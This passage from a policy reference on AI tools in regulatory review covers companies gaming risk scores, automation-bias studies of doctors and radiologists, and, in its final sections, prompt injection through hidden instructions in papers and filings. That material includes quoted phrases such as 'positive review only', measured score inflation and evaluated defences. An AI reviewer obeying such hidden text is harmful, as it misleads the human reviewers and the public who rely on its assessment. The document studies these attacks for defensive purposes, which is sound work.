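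Reviewers can try to counter bias by changing how they question the model, as other students in Levy's class do when they try to undo the bias their classmates put in. In tests on investment questions, CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* found that defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it, while presenting both a positive and a negative perspective helped most. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) found that a model's output also becomes biased when researchers tell it what they will use the output for, such as predicting share prices. An SEC examiner who asks for "signs of fraud" might therefore get a different account of the same filing from one who asks for a neutral summary. The agency could check this by asking the model both questions about old filings.

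### When filers can work out the score

In the example at the start, 50 of the 100 top-ranked filings had a serious problem. If companies with problems learn what lowers their rank, that number might fall to 20, which is still twice as many as random selection would find. If it fell to 10, the score would be no better than random selection. It could even fall below 10 if companies with something to hide work harder on their wording than honest ones do.

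Polishing makes the ranking worse because some companies polish their text more than others. Cao and colleagues found the most polishing at companies that needed outside money. Investors in those companies also have the most to lose from a misleading filing.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Cao and colleagues found a possible case in their own data, where the 2011 word list predicted share returns less well after its publication. Traders who act on a published signal can also make it less predictive, so companies' rewriting may not be the only cause.

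Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "strategic classification". They assume that people will change whatever is easy to change, and look for rules that still work afterwards. For the SEC, this means giving more weight to information that is hard to fake. A company can easily change its wording, but to report cash it does not have, it must also deceive its auditor and perhaps its bank. Cao, Liang and Moon, in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, argue that machine readers could even leave managers less discretion in financial statements, because numbers are easier to verify than tone.

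An agency could also try to measure how much companies polish their filings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) proposes a way to do this for the section of the annual report where managers discuss results, and argues that regulators can detect when optimism becomes manipulation. But if the SEC adopted such a measure, companies that could also run it could revise their drafts until the drafts passed.

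The SEC can make gaming harder by keeping the scoring rule secret, but secrecy also makes the agency less accountable. A company with a high score for a bad reason, perhaps because ordinary terms in its industry resemble warning signs, cannot challenge the score without knowing how the SEC produced it. The public also cannot tell whether the model detects misconduct or mostly flags small companies with inexperienced lawyers.

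Secrecy may not last, either, because the SEC publishes its staff's letters to companies after a review ends, and advisers can study which passages drew questions. Companies can also pay someone to test their drafts on language models. Morgan-Harrold, of the UK reporting agency Jones and Palmer, writes that the agency runs clients' reports through current models during production, and he presents this as a way to make the reports clearer for people as well as machines. His advice also includes "deliberate handling of silence on sensitive topics", which could mean explaining a gap or making it less noticeable.

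A reasonable compromise is to publish what a model is for, what data it uses and how often it is wrong, while keeping the exact formula private. To measure the error rate, the SEC has to read some filings regardless of their score. If staff in the example chose 20 of their 100 filings at random, they would find about 42 problems instead of 50. Over several years, or with a larger sample, those random readings would show how many problems the score misses and whether it still does better than chance. Companies would also know that a filing with a low score might still be read.

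## Patent examination and the experiments on whether people catch a tool's mistakes

Patent applicants have more freedom in their wording than companies that file with the SEC, which can soften their language but must report profits under standard names. Applicants are describing something they believe is new, and they may define their own terms for it. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reads the application's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover, and searches for prior art, which is any earlier patent, article or product that already contains the invention or makes it obvious. An examiner who finds close prior art can make the applicant narrow the claims or give up, but one who misses it may let the applicant charge others for using something that was not new.

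Suppose an applicant claims a jacket that closes with "interlocking flexible micro-elements", and an old patent calls the same thing a hook-and-loop fastener. A keyword search for the applicant's phrase will miss the old patent. Software that compares meanings is more likely to find it, because it can learn that the two phrases describe similar things, but it still depends on the applicant's wording. An examiner with ten years' experience of fasteners may recognise the closure from the drawing.

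### An AI search before the examiner's own

In 2022, the USPTO announced AI functions for PE2E Search, its examiners' search system. In October 2025, it announced a pilot called ASAP!, which runs an AI search before an examiner starts work and sends the results to the applicant.

According to the USPTO, the tool uses the application's text and its place in a standard classification of technologies to find similar content. It searches databases that include US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents. The applicant receives a list of up to ten documents, with the most relevant first, and may ignore it, amend the claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and get some fees back. The examiner considers the listed documents like any other search results, and has to cite one only when rejecting a claim because of it.

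This could help a small company learn that its idea is old before it pays a lawyer to argue about it, and the examiner may receive narrower claims. USPTO Director John Squires has called the pilot the first of many in patent examination, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026).

The tool's models were trained on public patent data, including the documents that earlier patents cite and people's ratings of how similar two documents are. The USPTO left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias. The models could still repeat gaps in past citations, much as the SEC's risk models are trained only on misconduct that somebody caught. If examiners in one field rarely cited foreign patents, a model trained on their citations might rank foreign patents too low.

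Few applicants joined at first. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) reported that the agency wanted at least 1,600 applications, but by mid-April 2026 had received 169 petitions and granted 76. The agency waived the fee, doubled the target to 3,200 and extended the deadline to 1 June, saying it needed more information to evaluate the program (USPTO, 2026). The pilot has since closed to new petitions.

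The USPTO's description of the pilot gives no accuracy figures. The agency planned to study how the list affects what applicants do, whether it could send such lists on a large scale, and perhaps how useful applicants find them. Those measures would not show how often the ten documents include the most damaging prior art. The USPTO could measure this by having some examiners search before they see the list, then counting how many of the documents they relied on were on the list.

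Even then, the pilot would reveal little about adversarial submissions. Applicants volunteered for it, and someone who had worded an application to hide prior art had little reason to ask for an extra search. The lists could also help such applicants in future. Each list becomes public when its application does, so a law firm could compare hundreds of them to study how wording affects the ranking.

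### What subject knowledge adds

In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) used an experiment and observational data on patent examination to study what happens when a machine-learning tool receives incomplete information, perhaps because the person who supplied it had something to gain. With incomplete inputs, the tool favoured prior art whose text resembled the application's. Users who knew the technical field could correct for some of this bias.

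This makes sense because an expert knows things that the applicant left out. In the jacket example, the expert can add "hook and loop" to the search, while a novice is likely to keep rephrasing the applicant's words. The finding is several years old, and today's language models are much better at recognising that two different phrases mean the same thing, but this helps less when the application omits the feature that would connect it to older work.

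An agency that buys a better search tool still needs people who know the field, which is a problem for the FDA and the NRC because both have lost staff. But experts help only if they keep using their knowledge after the tool gives them a plausible answer. Most of the good evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors a case with a known answer and deliberately have the tool give a wrong one.

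### Radiologists with a misleading tool

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the other 40.

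| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the study did not include radiologists working without AI. The gap between the columns therefore combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that nothing was at stake for patients and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

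Real tools have low error rates, which makes a large difference to overall accuracy. Based on the figures for the very experienced radiologists, overall accuracy is about 71% with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. If they used a tool that was wrong 5% of the time and followed it as readily, they would get more than 80% right. However, people may check a tool less carefully when it is seldom wrong, so each remaining mistake could be more likely to get through.

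Dratsch and colleagues tested whether people accept a wrong suggestion. A smaller study that Sánchez describes is closer to the main worry about review tools, which is that they will fail to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% by themselves and only 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, according to eye tracking, readers looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had missed.

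These figures give a rough estimate, based on real readers, for the worked example near the start of this reference, in which relaxed reviewers found only 20% of the flaws their tool missed. If readers find 71% of all cancers without the tool, and with it find 39% of the cancers it misses and accept every correct alert, the tool has to find about 52% of the cancers for them to do as well with it as without it. That is lower than the 75% required in the invented example, though ten readers are too few to give a precise figure.

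A good tool can easily meet this standard. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also describes, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers. It reduced the work of reading the images by 44%, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. The AI therefore more than made up for any loss of alertness among the readers.

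### Doctors with flawed advice from a language model

A language model gives its conclusion in fluent prose, which is closer to what a drug reviewer receives than the marks a mammography tool puts on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's normal recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

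The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors in the first group had the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second.

Those averages probably understate the effect of each bad recommendation. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three flawed ones, the adjusted drop on those three would be about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

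HHS lists training among the FDA's safeguards for Elsa, and this trial suggests that training isn't enough. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. The trial also had no group working without AI.

Seniority may protect people from a tool's mistakes better than a short course does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation published in 2026, tested trainees in breast imaging with wrong risk estimates from an AI. The more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to these errors, with an odds ratio of 0.09, though only 20 residents took part.

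Other trials are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used AMIE, Google's medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination of cardiologist and model led to fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. Because the 6.5% figure relies on the cardiologists' reports, it would leave out any hallucinations they missed.

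*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot with real patients and looked for signs that doctors had adopted its assessments. A classifier could barely tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, so the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how doctors would have handled a convincing false statement.

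Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so many of the doctors would have done better by copying its answers. An agency that warned its staff only about automation bias might make them more likely to ignore correct answers from a tool.

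### Do people trust algorithms more than human experts?

Some experiments with citizens and civil servants seem to contradict the medical results. Researchers showed Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and told them that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Citizens did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and civil servants in a later round also showed no general over-reliance on algorithms. In one round, citizens were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

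The results seem to conflict mostly because these experiments tested whether people trust a machine more than a person, while the trial in Pakistan tested whether bad advice makes people's answers worse. Both findings can be true. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

This means that a review tool can cause trouble for an agency even if it has no special influence over its users. Reviewers already accept some mistakes from colleagues and consultants. A language model can supply far more advice than a colleague, and it can give the same wrong advice to every reviewer who asks. The Dutch results are good news in one respect, because they suggest that civil servants don't regard an algorithm as infallible.

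### Why some people catch the mistakes

Expertise explains some of the differences between studies, although its effect varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did much worse, perhaps because a rating on a scale is harder to confirm than a bulge in an artery.

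The difficulty of checking an AI's output seems to matter in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most in tasks like colonoscopy because a doctor can check an alert by looking at the spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis requires redoing much of the reasoning. This fits the results well and suggests that reviewers will catch a wrong table reference more easily than a wrong judgment about whether a trial's control group was adequate.

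Time pressure probably matters too, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have competing tasks. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Both groups worked under the same limit, so the trial can't show how much better they would have done with an hour.

People's first impressions also affect which advice they accept. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. An officer with sound intuition could therefore overrule a bad recommendation, but one whose intuition is wrong might ignore a good one.

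### Losing the skill to work without the tool

Using a tool can change how well people later work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths.

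Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After they got it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

The study did not assign the AI at random, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. In the same data, people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found, according to HMP Global Learning Network. AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after the analysis adjusted for age and sex. But doctors might have used the AI for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, leaving lower-risk patients for the unassisted group. Venet Osmani, an expert on clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead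 to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection.

Some evidence points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal" that doctors who use these tools may learn from them. An AI that repeatedly marks flat, pale growths could teach a doctor to notice them. A tool's effect on skill may depend on whether people look for themselves before it alerts them.

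The AI's benefit to patients could outweigh a loss of this size as long as doctors keep using it. A randomised trial of 685 patients found that similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss becomes serious when the tool becomes unavailable, as Claude did at several agencies in 2026. An agency could then be worse off than if it had never adopted the tool, at least until its staff recovered their old habits. Nobody knows how long that would take, because the Polish study followed the doctors for only three months after the AI was introduced.

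### Judging before seeing the output

A simple way to keep reviewers independent is for them to form their own view before consulting the AI. A patent examiner could search for an hour before opening the AI's list. A medical officer could read the main trial report and write down any concerns before asking for a summary. Sánchez favours this approach for doctors, who would form hypotheses before consulting the system and then investigate any disagreement, but offers it as an untested framework.

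The experiments only indirectly support a rule that reviewers must judge first. The police officers who trusted their own judgment were less likely to follow a recommendation that contradicted it, which helps when the recommendation is wrong but does harm when it is right. The researchers who ran the GPT-4 trial thought that doctors might have dismissed correct suggestions because they were attached to their first diagnosis. The rule should therefore include a second step in which reviewers explain why they rejected the tool's finding.

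The method also uses up part of the time the tool was meant to save. It makes most sense for questions where a mistake would be serious and the reviewer can form a view in hours, such as whether a trial measured the right outcome. A person can't first search 40,000 pages for every mention of a chemical in any reasonable time, so the method is poorly suited to that kind of task.

### Links to the source

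If people defer more when checking is hard, making it easier should help. A link that opens the exact table behind a claim lets a reviewer check the claim in seconds. An explanation from the model can persuade the reviewer without providing any evidence to compare with the claim. Explanations had no effect on the police officers' trust, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez cites a review of safeguards for medical language models that also favors answers tied to identified sources.

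Links from a summary to its source pages work well for catching invented studies and wrong numbers, but not for catching omissions. An agency could partly fix this with software that shows which pages of the submission the summary drew on and shades the rest. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the summary used nothing from the appendix on liver tests. Most unused pages would be irrelevant, but a specialist could spot the few that looked important.

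### Planted errors

Agencies could also copy a method from the medical experiments and test their reviewers by making the tool wrong on purpose, as Dratsch's team did to learn how alert radiologists were. Airport security has long used a version of this test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

A review agency would need to plant several kinds of error, such as a false number in one summary and the omission of a serious side effect in another. The eye-tracking study suggests that omissions are essential to include, since readers' attention dropped when the AI failed to flag a cancer. If the test used only false statements, staff could score well by checking every sentence in a summary without ever opening the rest of the file.

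The results would be more useful for a division than for a person. If one reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If a division catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Pooling would also make the exercise feel less like a trap to staff, who may check everything twice if they fear punishment and so lose the benefit of the tool.

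A planted error could end up in a real decision. An agency can avoid this by planting errors only in closed applications, although reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested. With live applications, the agency would have to reveal each error within a day or so, before anyone relied on it. Planted errors measure how alert reviewers are, but the experiments described here don't show whether planting them keeps reviewers alert.

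### Samples reviewed without the tool

An agency can also have staff review some submissions, or parts of them, without AI. This gives them practice and shows whether their unaided work is getting worse. Sánchez proposes similar audits for doctors, along with records of how often they overrule the AI, and says both need testing.

Such a sample may have to be large, since the Polish study took 1,443 procedures to detect a fall of six percentage points. The USPTO receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year and could easily make a comparison of that size. The FDA could not, because it typically approves about 50 novel drugs a year. It would do better to test individual tasks, such as finding the protocol deviations in one trial report, because every application contains many such tasks.

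Reviewing a sample of submissions without the tool can do harm when the tool is good. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, some patients examined without it will leave with growths it would have detected. A regulator can avoid most of this harm by having two people review the same material, one with the tool and one without, and comparing their findings. This takes more staff time, but it also helps the review, since each person may find something the other missed.

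### From twelve minutes to ten months

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models and diagnosis comes from fixed written cases. A drug reviewer has months, works with specialists in other fields and can question the applicant, so the effect sizes in the medical trials probably don't carry over to drug review. A false statement about a trial has many chances to conflict with the statistician's reanalysis or the company's answers, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had only a few minutes to notice an error.

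The findings about omissions carry over better. Extra months help only if someone returns to the part of the file that the tool passed over, and a reviewer with a very large submission has to decide early where to look. A summary written in the first week could shape the team's questions for the rest of the review. Several specialists can protect against this if they read different parts of the file themselves, but much less if they all start from the same summary.

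Supervisors have a related problem, because they see an assessment with a colleague's name on it and may not know which sentences a language model wrote. Wrong advice can be about as harmful from a human expert as from an AI, so a supervisor has no reason to be more careful with an AI's mistake once a trusted colleague has adopted it. Keeping AI-drafted passages marked until the supervisor has signed would help.

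The evidence on expertise is encouraging for agencies with specialist reviewers, as long as the subject is familiar to them. An expert on existing reactors may be closer to a moderately experienced reader when reviewing a new design. The evidence on loss of skill is the least certain to apply to regulators, because spotting a growth on video is a different skill from judging a clinical trial.

Patent examination resembles the experiments more closely than the regulators' other tasks do. One examiner usually does most of the work on an application within hours, and the prior art that eventually defeats a claim provides something like a right answer. The USPTO could randomly assign some examiners to see the AI's list before they search and others to see it only afterwards. It could also include closed applications, remove the best document from the AI's list for each, and see which group still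 found it.

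## Hidden instructions in submitted documents: evidence from scientific peer review

In the medical experiments, researchers made the tool give wrong advice. An applicant might do the same by hiding an instruction in a submission, where the agency's language model will read it and the reviewer will not. The best evidence on whether this works comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference decides whether to accept them. As in regulatory review, the authors want a favourable decision on a document they wrote, and an overworked reviewer may give that document to an AI.

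### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

When a reviewer asks a language model to assess a file, the software combines the request and the file's contents into one text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers train models to give the user's request more weight than anything in the file, but this training doesn't always work, so the model may act on a sentence in the file that reads like a request.

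Older software had a similar flaw. Attackers could type database commands into an ordinary web form, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because there is no difference between commands and data inside the model. David C calls the models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage this confusion can cause.

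A hidden instruction differs from persuasive writing because it changes the task the AI tool is carrying out and gives the reviewer no argument to reject. A company that describes a small benefit as "meaningful" is making an argument, which the reviewer can read and reject. Gal (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording abstracts favourably can also raise an AI reviewer's scores, but a person can still read the reworded abstract.

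### The papers found in 2025

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints (drafts of research papers that authors post online) from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that a search for the same phrases a few days later found 18. Ten demanded a positive review, five told the model to recommend acceptance, and three gave it a detailed plan for a favourable report. The journal Nature also counted 18, by authors who listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

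The true number is probably higher, because Lin could find only already known phrases that remained in a paper's public version. An author could include the text in the copy sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper. Lin found no cases in four archives that serve other fields, so the practice may have started among computer scientists.

One author called the text inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it. Lin doubts this explanation, because a real trap would use a harmless instruction with a result that is easy to spot, and these instructions all helped the author. The near-identical wording suggests that many authors copied the text from one another, perhaps without much thought. An author interviewed in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) admitted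 that they had not considered a neutral instruction at the time.

Conferences responded with explicit rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, now classifies hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025, but by November 2026 they had appeared there too, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics article after its authors confirmed that they had inserted hidden instructions. The journal had published the article with the instructions still in it.

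### How far hidden text moved the scores

In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added hidden instructions to 100 papers submitted to ICLR and had five models rate the papers from 1 to 10. They began with four instructions that Lin had found in real papers, then had an AI revise two of them for up to three rounds, using the reviewing model's responses as feedback. The table shows average scores for the three commercial models.

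| Reviewing model | No hidden text | Most effective real text | Best score after AI revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.1. Instructions that the AI had refined against one model often worked on others. Those refined against GPT-5, for example, raised Gemini's scores by about two points and DeepSeek's by 2.7. An applicant therefore might not need to know which model an agency uses.

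Agencies don't usually ask their tools for a score, so missed flaws are a more relevant measure. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) created versions of a urology paper with flaws in different sections. Three models never recommended acceptance without hidden text, but almost always did with it. With hidden text, the share of reviews that identified every flaw in the methods section fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. In the worked example's terms, hidden text cut the share of flaws the tool finds by more than half.

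This was a single paper, and the models were small and already dated. They sometimes recommended acceptance even after identifying a flaw, so a reviewer who reads the tool's list of problems and ignores its verdict would still get some benefit from it.

Some newer models resist hidden instructions much better. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 machine-learning papers, adding the same short hidden instruction to each. Among papers that GPT-5.4 had rated below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the ratings of 9.5% and lifted only 1.8% to 8 or above. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 76% and 71%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also resisted well. The newest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from May 2026, was about as susceptible as Google's models from 2025, so an agency can't assume that a recent model will resist hidden instructions.

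These results reveal another risk of changing suppliers. When the FDA replaced Claude with Gemini as Elsa's main model, it may also have changed how easily a hidden instruction could mislead the tool. The Gemini models Li and colleagues tested were small and cheap, and Elsa may use a stronger one. An agency would miss this kind of difference if it compared two models only on files without hidden instructions.

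### Warnings, filters and pictures of the page

The easiest defence is to warn the model to disregard hidden instructions. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 or earlier whether to accept each of 180 medical manuscripts, then added hidden text asking for the opposite recommendation. The models changed their recommendation in 84.4% of the tests without a warning and 76.8% with one. The researchers concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help.

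The detailed results are more encouraging for regulators. The models had initially accepted most manuscripts, so in most of the tests the hidden text was an instruction to reject, whereas an applicant would want an approval.

| Change the hidden text asked for | Tests | Changed without a warning | Changed with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accept to reject | 643 | 86% | 81% |
| From reject to accept | 77 | 75% | 40% |

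A warning nearly halved the changes in the applicant's favour. The numbers are small, and some of these recommendations might have changed anyway, because the researchers didn't repeat the reviews without hidden text. A warning is easy to add and seems worth including, but with 40% of recommendations still changing, it is far from reliable. A model can also point out the hidden text and still be influenced by it. With the warning, DeepSeek's model pointed out the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%.

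A stronger defence removes hidden instructions before the reviewing model sees them. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model search each paper for instructions and delete them. It detected 97 of 100, and only three papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their original rating. A simpler version, which searched and scored in one step, caught only 24 of 100 instructions that the researchers had designed to escape detection. Evading the detector seems to have weakened the instructions, since only 25 of the 76 it missed raised the score by more than 1.5 points.

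Ready-made filters can do worse. One tested in *SafeReview* (2026) missed 88% of the strongest hidden instructions and wrongly flagged about 11% of clean papers. At that rate, a regulator would wrongly suspect about one honest applicant in nine. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, report no false alarms from a method that splits a paper into passages and compares each with known attacks. But an attacker can get around this method by writing something new, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases.

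The most promising check is to look for hidden text, whatever it says. Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text that software can recognise in a picture of the page. Someone should investigate any sentence that is in the file but not visible on the page. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tool that reads only pictures of pages would never receive the invisible text. Neither method helps with an instruction that is visible but buried deep in an appendix.

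Public funders face the same problem with grant applications. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every application to a standard form before the model reads it and recording any suspected instruction as part of the evaluation.

None of these defences checks whether the visible content is true. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a controlled test in which AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to AI-written papers that were not based on real experiments.

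### Conferences that hid text to catch their reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden instructions on its own reviewers in 2026. Some of them had agreed to use no AI, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the odds against any given pair were more than ten billion to one.

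The phrases appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's reviews, written by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. Someone checked each case by hand, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with papers of their own. The conference rejected the 497 papers concerned, about 2% of all submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows such rejections regardless of a paper's merit.

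The trap also showed that frontier models from early 2026 would follow hidden text. Most of those the organisers tested shortly before the submission deadline did so more than 80% of the time. The method came from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which also tested it on grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, where it worked in up to 89% of the AI-written reviews. These instructions were harmless, however, and a model that follows an instruction to include an odd phrase may still not follow one to praise a bad paper.

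The organisers acknowledge that the trap caught mainly careless people who pasted in the model's answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. An agency that forbids staff to use outside chatbots should expect some staff to use them, and those chatbots may lack the defences of the agency's official tool.

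Hidden text from organisers can also lead reviewers to blame the wrong people. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used a similar trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), reviewer Sören Auer rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had written the hidden text. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer also argued that traps damage trust between organisers and reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

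Regulators can apply the same idea more easily by testing the tool instead of the staff. An agency could add a harmless hidden instruction to copies of old submissions and check whether its tool follows it. The agency should also test instructions to leave out a safety problem, since a model may respond differently to those than to harmless ones.

### Would penalties deter an applicant?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden instruction in a submission to a regulator. This is only mildly reassuring, because no agency is known to have searched its archive for them. The closest confirmed case comes from the courts. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that such text could bias an AI summary without a judge ever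 seeing the text.

A drug company has much more to lose than that plaintiff. US law makes it a crime to knowingly deceive a federal agency about a material fact. A hidden instruction to a language model isn't a factual claim, so prosecutors might have to show that the company used it to conceal something, but the company would struggle to explain it innocently. The company will also need the agency's approval for its next product, and reviewers who found hidden text in one file would distrust its other files.

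The FDA also keeps the submission in its archive, where a company can't quietly replace it the way authors can remove hidden instructions from a paper before publishing it. Better detectors in 2030 may find instructions that today's detectors miss. Companies therefore have a reason to check their own files for text that a contractor or employee added. They could do this when they run submissions through AI before filing, as Turow advises.

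Requiring names on a submission does little by itself to deter hidden instructions. Researchers put their names on the 2025 preprints that contained them, and some apparently didn't think they were doing anything wrong. An agency can remove that excuse by stating that hidden instructions are a form of deception and grounds for refusing a submission.

The chance of detection matters as much as the penalty. Suppose an applicant who gets caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain to make the attempt unprofitable on average. At 50%, it only has to exceed the gain. Scanning every file on arrival is probably a cheaper way to discourage applicants than seeking very large fines.

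### Large files, outsiders and agents

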